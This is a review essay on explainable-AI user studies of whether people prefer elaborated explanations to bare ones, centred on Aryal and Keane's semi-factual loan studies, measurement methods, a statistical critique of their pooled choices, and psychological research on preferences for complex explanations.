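# Do people prefer elaborated explanations to bare ones? What user studies of explainable AI have found

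## What an elaborated explanation adds, and how preference is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a given output. An explanation can be one short statement, or it can add the causes and background needed to understand that statement. Researchers have seldom asked people which they prefer. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 (0.7%) reported a study with human participants.

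A loan decision shows what is at issue. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, describe a bank customer called Mark, who has a credit score of 550, asks for $20,000 and gets it. He wonders whether he could have borrowed more. The bank's system might answer him in any of these ways:

- "Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan."
- "Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan, because you have a fair credit score."
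- "Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have got the loan, because the system has assessed your application."

The sentence with nothing added is a bare explanation, the shortest version in a comparison. It gives one reason or one altered input, with no supporting cause or context. Adding the credit score makes it an elaborated explanation, which includes further causes, mechanisms or context. The clause about the assessed application is phrased as a reason but gives Mark no information, so it is what psychologists call a placebic explanation. It is exactly as long as the clause about the credit score, so it can serve as a length-matched control, which has as many words as the elaborated explanation but lacks its added causal content. Causal content here means the number and relevance of the causes and mechanisms in an explanation, whatever its length. The explanandum is the decision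 being explained, in this case the approval of Mark's loan.

### Four senses of "more"

"More explanation" can just mean more words. The credit-score version and the empty version are each seven words longer than the bare one, so a reader who liked explanations only for their length would like both equally.

"Elaborated" can mean giving more causes, and in that sense only the credit-score version qualifies. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, measured complexity by counting the causes in an explanation. They took the measure from the psychologists Pacer and Lombrozo, who call it node simplicity.

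A bank could also describe a single cause in more detail. Replacing "a fair credit score" with "a credit score of 550, at the low end of fair" would make the explanation longer and more concrete without adding a cause. Blom and colleagues describe an experiment by Bechlivanidis and colleagues that isolated this difference by presenting the same three facts in general terms in an abstract explanation and in specific terms in a concrete one.

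The last element is context, the circumstances around a decision that did not cause it. Mark's friend Mary, who has a credit score of 300, asked the same bank for $70,000 and was refused. Her case would help Mark see how he compares with other applicants, although it played no part in getting him his loan. The line between context and cause is not sharp. Blom and colleagues worked with a reasoning system that infers, for example, whether a ship is fishing illegally, using background knowledge about the location of ports and the boundaries of fishing zones. A logician would count those facts as premises of the conclusion, and so among its causes, but a naval officer might see them as context.

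A study that compares only the bare version with the credit-score version changes both the wording and the causes. If people prefer the longer version, that result alone cannot show whether the wording or the causes produced the preference.

### Counterfactuals, semi-factuals and the taste for sparse explanations

Mark's explanations are all semi-factuals, statements that the outcome would have been the same even if an input had changed. The better-known counterfactual explanation is a statement of how a changed input would have changed the outcome. Suppose the bank refuses a customer who wants $70,000. A counterfactual would be "If only you had asked for $68,000, we would have approved it." A semi-factual would be "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused."

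Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, formally distinguish counterfactuals from semi-factuals. Let *x* be the customer's features, such as income and loan amount, and *y* the system's decision. Both kinds of explanation describe an altered customer *x′* with a decision *y′*. The decision changes in a counterfactual (*y′* ≠ *y*) and stays the same in a semi-factual (*y′* = *y*). Designers of counterfactual methods typically look for a small change to the features that changes the decision. Designers of semi-factual methods want a large change that leaves the decision the same, because a larger change makes the "even if" more convincing.

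Counterfactuals and semi-factuals also affect readers' beliefs about causes differently. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne, which the same survey reviews, people read about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. The counterfactual that another dessert would not have caused the reaction led readers to see his choice as more of a cause. The semi-factual that a banana split would also have caused it led them to see his choice as less of one. A bare semi-factual therefore makes one cause seem less important without offering another. Mark learns that the size of the loan mattered less than he had thought, and he may well ask what mattered instead.

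XAI designers have usually aimed at sparse explanations, meaning ones that change few features. The count is

S(*x*, *x′*) = Σ 1(*x*ₚ ≠ *x′*ₚ),

where the term in the sum is 1 if feature *p* differs between the real and the altered customer and 0 if it does not. The habit persists. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, present a method for finding counterfactuals that a person could realistically act on, and they penalise every changed feature. They give two reasons, that fewer changes make an explanation easier to interpret and that people like to reach their goal with minimal adjustments. The second reason concerns the cost of following advice. It has no force for a semi-factual like Mark's, which requires no action from him.

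For the claim about interpretation, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) appeals to cognitive science, saying that people generally prefer short explanations. But Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and concluded that the case for sparsity, or changing few features, rested on intuition, sometimes with a brief appeal to the limits of working memory. Most researchers gave no ideal number of changed features, and the few who did gave figures ranging from one or two up to between eight and thirty.

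A designer could add a cause to an explanation, making it longer, without making it less sparse. Mark's bare and elaborated explanations both change one feature, the loan amount. The elaborated one adds the credit score as a cause but doesn't change its value, so both explanations score 1 on the formula.

### Measures of what people report

Subjective measures record whether participants say they prefer an explanation, feel satisfied by it, or trust the system more because of it, while objective measures record what participants can do after reading it.

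The most direct subjective measure is the forced choice, in which participants see two explanations and must pick one. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), describe it as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". It is sensitive, because even a slight preference produces a choice, but it shows only the direction of a preference and not its strength. A participant who finds the rejected explanation adequate is recorded the same way as one who finds it useless, and participants cannot answer that the two are equally good. Results also depend heavily on the question. Aryal and Keane asked which explanation would be the most useful feedback to the customer, and a participant might answer differently if asked which one they would rather read.

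*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured preference on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one explanation to a strong preference for the other, with a midpoint for liking both equally. Unlike a forced choice between the two, this scale captures how strong a preference is and allows for indifference, but participants still judge each explanation against the other.

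In a separate rating, participants score each explanation on its own. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 206 people who had rated 30 counterfactual explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including completeness, trust and feasibility. Separate ratings can show that both versions are good or that both are poor, which a forced choice cannot. They are noisier than forced choices because people use scales differently. Domnich and colleagues found that some groups of participants scored generally high and others generally low. Some studies combine features of both measures. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023), participants saw a counterfactual and a semi-factual together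 and rated the usefulness of each from 1 to 5, so they could compare the two while rating them.

Many researchers use a ready-made questionnaire, the explanation satisfaction scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Participants mark their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements, which in shortened form are:

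1. From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the tool.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the tool is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

The version the same group published in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) omits the statement about trust, but *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) still used eight items.

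The scale is tilted towards elaborated explanations over bare ones. An explanation scores higher on statements 3 and 4 if it contains enough, but no statement lowers its score for containing too much. An early draft included a statement about irrelevant details, but Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after trying the draft on 35 practitioners, many of whom found that statement confusing. They also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated good and bad accounts of how cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation work, and the good ones scored higher, by a margin just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. This check does not settle the concern, because the bad accounts were sparse and also contained irrelevant details and errors, so it is unclear which fault lowered their scores. Most of the statements also concern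 how a tool works in general, and a good explanation of one loan decision may not reveal much about that.

A question about the level of detail can cover what the dropped item would have measured. Winikoff asked whether each explanation gave too little detail, about the right amount or too much. Domnich and colleagues used a scale from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with 0 as the ideal. Such measures can show that an explanation fails in either direction, but they do not identify which part was superfluous. An average near 0 can also mean either that the group was satisfied or that it was evenly split between people who wanted more and people who wanted less.

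### Measures of what people can do

*Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may report satisfaction with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) raise the same concern in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, treats satisfaction and comprehension as separate goals of evaluation.

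The usual objective test is prediction. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict what the system will decide, whether or not that decision is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and a decision, and say what would have to change for the system to decide otherwise. Someone who has read Mark's explanation might have to predict the decision for an applicant with the same credit score who wants $50,000. Such tests help assess whether an explanation is true as well as clear, since a reader who follows a false one will tend to predict wrongly. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes this point about counterfactual simulation.

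If the system is usually right, a participant in a prediction test can score well by working out the correct answer and ignoring the explanation. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong. They also required a prediction for every case, so that an explanation useful only for a narrow set of cases would gain no advantage. The choice of cases also matters. Readers of the bare version can only guess when the new applicants differ from Mark in their credit scores, but knowing about his score hardly helps when they differ only in the amount they ask for.

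Other objective tests examine the decisions participants make after seeing the system's advice and an explanation. The researcher checks for appropriate reliance, meaning that participants accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A trust rating cannot replace this test, because an explanation that raises trust in a faulty system does harm. Neither prediction nor decision tests measure preference, since a person may do well with an explanation they found tedious.

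### Who sees which explanation

Any of these measures can be used in a within-subject or a between-subject design. In a within-subject design, every participant sees all the versions. Each person's ratings are compared with their own, so habitually high or low scorers don't distort the comparison and the study needs fewer participants. But seeing all the versions makes the differences between them obvious, and a reader who has just seen the credit score in one text may notice its absence from the next. Researchers vary the order of presentation to even out such effects, but participants still know what the alternative was. In a between-subject design, different people see different versions. This is closer to the position of a real customer, who gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. It requires more participants, and those who read only the bare version may rate it highly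 because they do not know what it leaves out.

Winikoff's study combined the designs. His software explains the actions of artificial agents, here a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. It can give a full explanation or a contrastive one, which answers the question "why this instead of that?" and leaves out anything irrelevant to the difference. In one of his examples, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee. The full explanation lists six factors, while the contrastive one, on why it did not take a colleague's card, lists two. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and collected ratings of quality, detail and trust from the groups. At the end he showed everyone both kinds side by side and asked which they preferred. The final sample was 104 people.

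Some researchers who have used these measures think people want the added causes, others think people want the shorter version, and others think the right amount depends on the event, the person and the setting. They also disagree about whether readers respond to the causal content or just to the extra words, whether the answer depends on how the question is asked, and whether the explanation people prefer also helps them understand the system and make good decisions.

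## The view that people want the added cause: the "even if" loan studies

In March 2026, Saugat Aryal and Mark Keane published the most direct test of whether people want the added cause. The example of Mark and his loan comes from their paper. They built an algorithm that adds a reason to an "even if" statement, or semi-factual, then asked people to choose between the statement with the reason and the statement without it. People chose the version with the reason most of the time.

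### What a semi-factual leaves open

The bare statement plays down the size of Mark's loan as a cause and leaves him to ask what mattered instead. There is good evidence that "even if" thoughts play down a cause. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002), 367 students read a story about a runner who sprains an ankle the day before an Olympic race, picks the better known of two painkillers, suffers its side effects and finishes fourth. Some students then completed a thought beginning "even if", some completed one beginning "if only", and the rest did neither. All of them rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of drug had led to the runner's failure. The average rating was 4.82 after "even if" thoughts and 5.67 among students who completed neither. After "if only" thoughts it was 5.23, which did not differ reliably from either of the other averages.

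The story's ending also varied, and one version resembles a bank customer's experience. Students who read that athletes on the other drug had the same side effects gave the choice of drug a causal rating of 4.26. Those who read nothing about the other drug gave it 5.25, and those who read that it had no side effects gave it 6.23. An earlier report of the experiment, *Thinking about What Might Have Been* (1999), also found that "even if" thoughts lowered causal judgements.

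The drop is modest, about one point on a nine-point scale. The students rated only one cause, the drug decision, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they looked for another. It is plausible that people who lose one cause want a replacement, but that claim needs separate evidence.

A second argument for adding the reason is that the bare statement can mislead, whether or not people want more than that. In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane said that a semi-factual should be true "other things being equal", and that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other features. By 2026 they doubted that semi-factuals assume this. Mark's credit score is 550 whether he asks for $20,000 or $65,000, but it may matter much more to the decision on the larger loan. If it does, the bare statement leaves out a condition, and Mark could mislead his friend Mary, whose score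 is 300, by repeating it to her.

The usual way of generating semi-factuals makes this worse. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of them. Designers usually want the change to be large but also to involve few features, and these aims conflict. Many settle for a very large change to a single feature. The larger that change, the stranger it is that the decision stayed the same.

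### Finding the hidden feature

Aryal and Keane call the altered feature the "key feature" and the unmentioned one that supports the outcome the "hidden feature". Their method, informative semi-factuals (ISF), finds the hidden feature by moving from the real customer to the altered one in small steps and recording how much each feature contributes to the outcome along the way.

For Mark, the real customer *x* asks for $20,000 and the altered customer *x′* asks for $65,000. The algorithm creates ten customers between them. If they are evenly spaced, each asks for about $4,100 more than the one before.

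At each step the algorithm calculates every feature's marginal contribution, meaning how far that feature pushes the model towards its decision. It uses SHAP, a common technique for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP can separate a feature's individual contribution from its joint contribution with other features, and Aryal and Keane use only the individual contribution. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

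Mark's request for $20,000 counts in favour of the model accepting his application. As the request grows, it counts less in his favour, and the model might eventually reject him if nothing else compensated. In Mark's case, his credit score contributes more as the loan amount contributes less. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern.

To detect it they use a standard test for trends, which yields a number called Kendall's tau. Ten steps can be paired in 45 ways. For a feature *f*, let *C* be the number of pairs in which its contribution is higher at the later step, and *D* the number in which it is lower. Leaving ties aside,

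τ(*f*) = (*C* − *D*) / 45,

which runs from −1 for a contribution that falls at every step to 1 for one that always rises. The two sides of the seesaw can then be written as follows:

- The key feature *k* weakens: τ(*k*) ≤ ε, where Aryal and Keane set ε at −0.3.
- The hidden feature *h* strengthens over the same steps: τ(*h*) > 0.

An informative semi-factual names both features. Suppose, for illustration, that the contribution of Mark's loan amount falls in 43 of the 45 pairs and rises in 2, while that of his credit score rises in 40 and falls in 5. The loan amount then has a tau of −0.91 and the credit score one of 0.78. The first contribution clearly tends to fall as the second rises, so the bank can tell Mark that he would have got $65,000 because he has a fair credit score.

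The threshold of −0.3 is lenient, since a key feature whose contribution falls in 30 pairs and rises in the other 15 would pass. Tau measures only how consistent a trend is, so a contribution that grew by a tiny amount at every step would score a perfect 1. The trend alone therefore doesn't justify the "because" in the finished sentence.

ISF searches with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of 50 candidate semi-factuals over 100 generations while requiring that the decision stay the same. Aryal and Keane ran it on about 38,000 cases from five datasets and compared its output with the best from eight existing methods. In four datasets, almost all of ISF's semi-factuals had the seesaw pattern. They also changed fewer features than the other methods' semi-factuals and were more securely inside the original class in every dataset. In most datasets, they were further from the real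 case and closer to realistic data.

A check in the paper's appendix may matter more for designers. Aryal and Keane examined 10,300 of the best semi-factuals from the eight existing methods and found the pattern in 9,175 of them (89%), although none of the methods explicitly computes it. Most of the explanations could therefore have mentioned a hidden feature but didn't.

### The study whose design they borrowed

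To find out whether people would want to hear about the hidden feature, Aryal and Keane adapted a user study from Kenny and Huang's *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*. Kenny and Huang had instead studied when people find a semi-factual more useful than a counterfactual, and they expected the answer to depend on whether the customer got the loan. They argued that "even if" makes a customer's position look hopeless after a refusal but can reveal a better deal after an acceptance.

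Kenny and Huang recruited 15 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and showed them three accepted and three rejected loans. In one, a woman called Kate has borrowed $932 over six months. According to the semi-factual, she could raise the amount to $2,841 and hold four or five credit cards, and the bank would still accept her. According to the counterfactual, the bank would have rejected her if she had asked for 44 months and had less than $100 in savings. Kenny and Huang deliberately let participants decide what "useful" meant.

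For accepted loans, the semi-factuals averaged 3.60 out of 5 for usefulness and the counterfactuals 2.33. For rejected loans the order reversed, with 2.6 for semi-factuals and 4.53 for counterfactuals. The semi-factual always comes first in the printed questionnaire, but an advantage from coming first cannot explain the reversal.

People rated bare semi-factuals as fairly useful after good news, but below the middle of the scale after bad news. Both kinds of explanation were bare, so the ratings don't show whether people prefer elaborated ones.

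Aryal and Keane overstate the case when they describe this as the only XAI user test in the area that they know of, since their own survey reviews older tests under other names. Doyle and colleagues found that people judged semi-factual cases better explanations of medical decisions than the most similar past cases. Nugent and colleagues found higher satisfaction and confidence with semi-factuals than with similar cases. These tests compared one kind of example with another, whereas the 2026 study kept the semi-factual fixed and added a cause to it.

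### User Study 1: a reason or no reason

Aryal and Keane also recruited 15 people through Prolific, all native English speakers. Each read 32 loan scenarios, half accepted and half rejected. A table listed five features: the duration of the loan, its amount, the customer's age, the percentage of monthly income that would go on repayments, and the number of existing loans. Two pieces of feedback that a bank official might give appeared below the table, identical except that one ended with a reason. Their order varied between scenarios. Participants had to pick the one most useful to the customer.

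In the paper's two sample scenarios, the elaborated feedback differs from the bare feedback only by a short "because" clause. In the first, another Kate has borrowed $2,063 over six months. The bare feedback is that the bank would have accepted her even if she had increased the duration to 55 months, and the elaborated feedback adds "because your Amount is $2063". In the second, Cora, who is 57, was refused a loan of $14,318. The bare feedback is that the bank would still have rejected her if she had cut the amount to $1,397, and the elaborated feedback adds "because your Age is 57".

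Participants chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for accepted loans (on average, about 11 of 16) and 80% of the time for rejected ones (about 13 of 16). Aryal and Keane report both results as significant at *p* < 0.0001.

These reasons give less information than the one Mark gets. "A fair credit score" tells him how the bank rates his score, and credit scores did not appear in the user study. Kate's clause repeats a figure that the participant could already see in the table and adds only that this figure accounts for the decision. Participants still chose the explanations with this small addition most of the time, which supports the view that people want causes, although the study had no length-matched control.

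The instructions may also have favored the longer version. Participants read that the feedback "advises the customer about features of their application that impact the decision", and feedback that names two features fits that description better than feedback that names one.

The gap between acceptances and rejections may arise because bare feedback is more useful after an acceptance, although Aryal and Keane did not test this. Kate learns that she can take much longer to repay, whereas Cora learns only that an option is unavailable. A reason would at least show Cora what the obstacle is, and she might want to challenge a decision that depended on her age.

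The ratings Kenny and Huang collected are a reason for caution about the 80%. Their participants found semi-factuals of little use after a rejection and much preferred counterfactuals. Both explanations offered in Cora's case were semi-factuals, so participants could not say that she should have been told what to change. The elaborated version therefore got its highest figure in a situation where people might well have preferred a different kind of explanation to both.

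Participants did not have to do anything with the feedback either, such as predict the bank's next decision. Other semi-factuals have been tested this way. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic trained people on nine examples of how a software agent behaved, each with semi-factuals explaining why it had not taken certain other actions, and then questioned them about its behaviour. People who saw explanations from one of their two methods got 75.00% of the questions right, and those who saw explanations from the other got 77.58%. No comparable test exists for Kate's two pieces of feedback, so it is unknown whether the reason that participants liked would have taught them anything about how the bank decides.

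### User Study 2: a larger or a smaller change

Aryal and Keane then removed the reasons and repeated the format with 15 new participants and another 32 scenarios. Each pair consisted of two bare semi-factuals about the same key feature, one that ISF classed as good and one that it classed as bad. The good one had a far-off value and a strong seesaw (a tau between −1 and −0.8 for the key feature), while the bad one had a closer value and a weaker seesaw (between −0.6 and −0.3).

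One customer, Aisha, is repaying her loan with 1% of her monthly income. In the good version of the explanation, she learns that the bank would have accepted her even at 4%, and in the bad version, even at 2.5%. Another customer, Esme, has four existing loans, and her application was rejected. In the good version, she learns that she would have been rejected even with two loans, and in the bad version, even with three.

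People chose the good version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% for rejected ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that readers may "know", at some level, that another factor is involved and have some sense of its strength, even when the explanation does not name it.

A simpler explanation is that in both scenarios the good version implies the bad one and adds to it, which a participant can see without suspecting a hidden feature. If the bank would accept Aisha at 4%, she can infer that it would also accept her at 2.5%, but not the reverse. Esme can reason the same way about her loans. Aryal and Keane had themselves argued in the survey that larger differences make a semi-factual more convincing. To separate the two accounts, they would have needed pairs in which the values were equally far off and only the seesaw differed.

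Even the rule that larger is better has exceptions. Doyle and colleagues, whose early work the survey describes, argued that a case close to the boundary between two decisions can be less convincing because it may look like an outlier. Halfway through one of their user tests, they had to redefine which differences counted as convincing to match what people thought.

The two studies had nearly the same results, 69% in both for acceptances and 80% and 81% for rejections. Participants apparently favoured feedback that named a cause about as often as feedback that quoted a more extreme number. This suggests that the participants in User Study 1 may have been choosing whichever feedback told the customer more, rather than favouring causes in particular. That would still count in favour of elaboration, but a bank could then satisfy its customers by using a more extreme value in the "even if" and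 leaving out the reason. The similarity is only suggestive, because different people took part in the two studies, nobody chose between a reason and a more extreme value, and with 15 people in each study the percentages are much less precise than they look.

### Fifteen people and 240 choices

In User Study 1, 15 people each made 16 choices for each loan outcome, giving 240 choices per outcome. Aryal and Keane analysed these with binomial tests, which treat every choice as independent. They must have pooled the choices to get *p* < 0.0001 for the 69% result, because a test that counted each person once could not have produced so small a value from a split of roughly ten to five.

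Someone who likes reasons will tend to pick them in scenario after scenario, so the study's 240 choices are not independent. The reported 69% could mean that all 15 people picked the reason about 11 times out of 16, or that ten people nearly always picked it and five hardly ever did. In the second case, the 240 choices show little more than the preferences of 15 people.

Biologists have the same problem when they take many cells from a few animals, and Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, give a simple correction. With *n* animals, *m* cells from each and a correlation *r* between cells from the same animal, the effective sample size is

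*n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

If cells from one animal are no more alike than cells from different animals, *r* is 0 and every cell counts as an independent measurement. *r* rises to 1 when cells from the same animal are identical, and each animal then counts as a single measurement. With 10 animals, 20 cells from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 measurements are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The correction can change a conclusion. When Sikkel and colleagues compared failing and healthy rat hearts, one difference had a *p*-value of 0.018 if they treated the cells as independent and 0.109 if they allowed for clustering. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, which covers similar data from neuroscience, reports that ignoring the clusters can considerably raise the rate of false positives.

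For the loan study, people take the place of animals and choices the place of cells, which gives an effective sample of 240 / (1 + 15*r*) for each outcome. The strength of the evidence against an even split is then

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / effective sample),

where *p* is the share of choices that went to the elaborated version. By the usual standard, a *z* above 1.96 is significant. Aryal and Keane do not report *r*, so the values in this table are an illustration of what it could do to their results.

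| Assumed correlation *r* | Effective sample | *z* for 69% (accepted) | *z* for 80% (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The result for rejected loans stays significant even in the worst case, where each person's 16 choices count as only one. The result for accepted loans stays significant unless the correlation between a person's choices, *r*, exceeds about 0.53. Its reported level of *p* < 0.0001 would require an *r* below about 0.09, which seems unlikely when people answer the same question 16 times in a row. At *r* = 0.3, the margin of error around 69% runs from about 55% to 83%. The same calculations apply to User Study 2, whose percentages are almost identical.

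Kenny and Huang avoided the difficulty by averaging each participant's ratings before running their tests, so that 15 people supplied 15 data points for each comparison. They calculated their sample size by assuming a large effect, an average difference equal to 0.8 of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's paired scores. Aryal and Keane could similarly have calculated the share of each person's choices that went to the version with the reason. Publishing those 15 shares would also show whether the minority of choices for the bare version came from everyone occasionally or from a few people who consistently wanted less.

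Choices about the same scenario can be correlated, just as choices by the same person can. If "because your Age is 57" struck nearly everyone as worth knowing, or as outrageous, all 15 choices about Cora would tend to go the same way for a reason peculiar to her case. Fixing this would take more varied decisions, not more participants. The decisions tested so far vary little, since Aryal and Keane drew their loans from the same public dataset of German credit applications that Kenny and Huang had used.

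## Further evidence that people prefer fuller explanations

The loan studies covered only one kind of decision. Psychologists have found a similar preference for fuller explanations on questions about history, health and law, and researchers studying other AI systems have found that people usually rate the fuller of two explanations higher. In both fields, some additions did little or nothing to make people prefer an explanation.

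### Everyday questions with several causes

*Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on why people sometimes favour explanations with more causes. The same four psychologists had found this preference in two experiments published in 2017.

For one of these they collected 24 answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The set included three answers to each of eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 participants read one answer, rated from 1 to 7 whether it was a good explanation, and then rated it on 20 other points, such as how complex it was, how well written it was and whether its parts fitted together.

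Answers that participants found more complex also got higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), although the psychologists had expected simpler answers to do better. To find out what kind of complexity mattered, they diagrammed the causes in each answer and counted the root causes, meaning those the answer did not explain. If an answer traces a famine to a failed harvest and the failed harvest to a drought, the drought is its only root cause. Quality ratings rose with the number of root causes (a correlation of 0.64) and almost as strongly with the number of words (0.60).

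Length and root causes both still predicted quality when the psychologists put them into one statistical model. When they added ratings of how well written each answer was, the partial correlation for length fell from 0.52 to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. The partial correlation for root causes fell less, from 0.51 to 0.43, but it also missed the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.08). With only 24 answers, it is hard to separate three qualities that tend to go together, so this is weak evidence that causes matter more than length.

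Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more causes, but not to answers with more steps between a root cause and the event (a correlation of 0.08). Ratings of coherence, or how well an answer's parts fitted together, correlated with quality at 0.82, higher than any measure of complexity.

Correlations cannot show that extra causes produced the higher ratings, so in the other experiment the psychologists varied the causes themselves. They wrote two explanations, A and B, for each of six questions, and joined them to make a longer one, AB. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, give a short form of one set, on why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy:

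- A: The policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations.
- B: People were living longer, and wealthier couples could pay the fine for breaking the rule.
- AB: Both of the above.

Each of 90 participants read one version of the answer to each question, so nobody could compare versions. Across the six questions, 75 of the 90 gave the AB explanations a higher average rating than the A and B explanations.

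That figure probably overstates the preference for more causes. AB always contains the better of A and B, so it would beat their average even if people judged it only by that part. A stricter test compares AB with the better part alone. AB scored higher on all six questions, but the difference was significant on only three and nearly significant on a fourth (*p* = 0.07). On a question about vaccines there was almost no difference (*p* = 0.77). AB was also about twice as long as either part, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more causes from the effect of greater length.

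Before reading each explanation, participants said how many reasons a good answer should include. Most of the AB explanations gave more reasons than that, yet none scored lower than A or B. If an explanation can have too many causes, these explanations did not reach that point.

### Why more causes might satisfy

The psychologists proposed in 2017 that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. Exemptions for some groups might not be enough to keep China's population growing, but exemptions, longer lives and affordable fines together might be. The idea can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that several causes act independently and that cause *i* would produce the event with probability *p*ᵢ. The probability that at least one of them does so is

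P(event | causes) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If each probability is 0.5, one cause makes the event 50% likely, two make it 75% likely and three make it 87.5% likely. Each cause makes the event less surprising, but by less than the cause before it.

A longer list is also less likely to be true throughout. If two independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, there is a 64% chance that both are. People who judged explanations by their chance of being correct should therefore have preferred A or B alone to AB. The participants seem to have taken the causes on trust. One of the explanations about China relied on a fall in the death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

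This may help explain why experiments on simplicity often have the opposite result. In a typical experiment, participants work out which causes were present and are told that each cause always produces its effect. One cause then guarantees the event, so a second adds nothing. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when two causes were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and it reversed under another arrangement.

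Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, distinguish working out what the causes were from choosing which known causes to mention. A bank that explains its own model's decision is choosing which causes to mention. They argue that people judge a combination of causes as a unit, the same way they judge a single cause. Someone with a stomachache may find "because I ate the entire dessert plate" a better explanation than either the chocolate cake or the blueberry pie alone. But if they eat chocolate cake at every meal and blueberry pie hardly ever, the pie alone may be the better explanation, because adding a cause that was present all along can weaken an explanation.

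Some independent evidence suggests that people want sufficient causes. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people asked to explain why two situations turned out differently preferred a set of causes that together sufficed for the effect over the single factor that differed between the situations.

People may also expect real events to have several causes, whether or not a list of them makes the event seem inevitable. A commentary on the 2017 work, the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, points out that accurate explanations of many behaviours must include both genes and environment. The 2017 participants did expect several causes. Their average answers ranged from 3.8 to 5.7, depending on the question, on a scale from 1 (a single reason) to 7 (many). This expectation could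 explain why they liked AB, but not why they still liked it when it gave more causes than they had asked for.

In the 2023 experiments, Zemla and colleagues looked at mechanisms, the processes by which causes produce their effects. Someone could explain why leaves change colour in autumn by naming only the cause, which is that their chlorophyll breaks down. To describe the mechanism, they would add that chlorophyll is the pigment that makes leaves green, and that other colours show once it has gone.

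Across the five experiments, people were less inclined to favour the explanation with fewer causes when the explanations included mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people often judge competing explanations by how likely they are to be correct, which favours those with fewer causes. When mechanisms are included, people can also judge how well an explanation describes the way each cause works. An explanation with two causes can include two mechanisms, so it gives a fuller account and a greater sense of understanding.

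The reasons in Aryal and Keane's loan studies named causes without mechanisms. Cora learned that her age counted against her, but not why the bank would see a 57-year-old as a greater risk. If Zemla and colleagues are right, explaining why should make the elaborated feedback even more attractive.

### Shortening a logical proof

Blom and colleagues tested the preference on a system whose full reasoning is available as a logical proof. Such a proof contains far more than most readers want, so they wrote three rules for shortening it:

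- *Flatten Logic* removes restatements of facts and steps that only join facts together.
- *Flatten Rules* removes the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion.
- *Filter Knowledge* removes background knowledge.

One example is a prediction that a blizzard will develop in Alaska. The shortest explanation lists only the weather service's forecasts of cold ground, high humidity, high winds and heavy snow. A longer one adds, in a footnote, the general rule that a blizzard is likely when these four conditions occur together. The complete proof also states each forecast twice and then repeats the forecasts in groups of two, three and four. It is about 300 words long, compared with about 60 for the version that adds only the rule.

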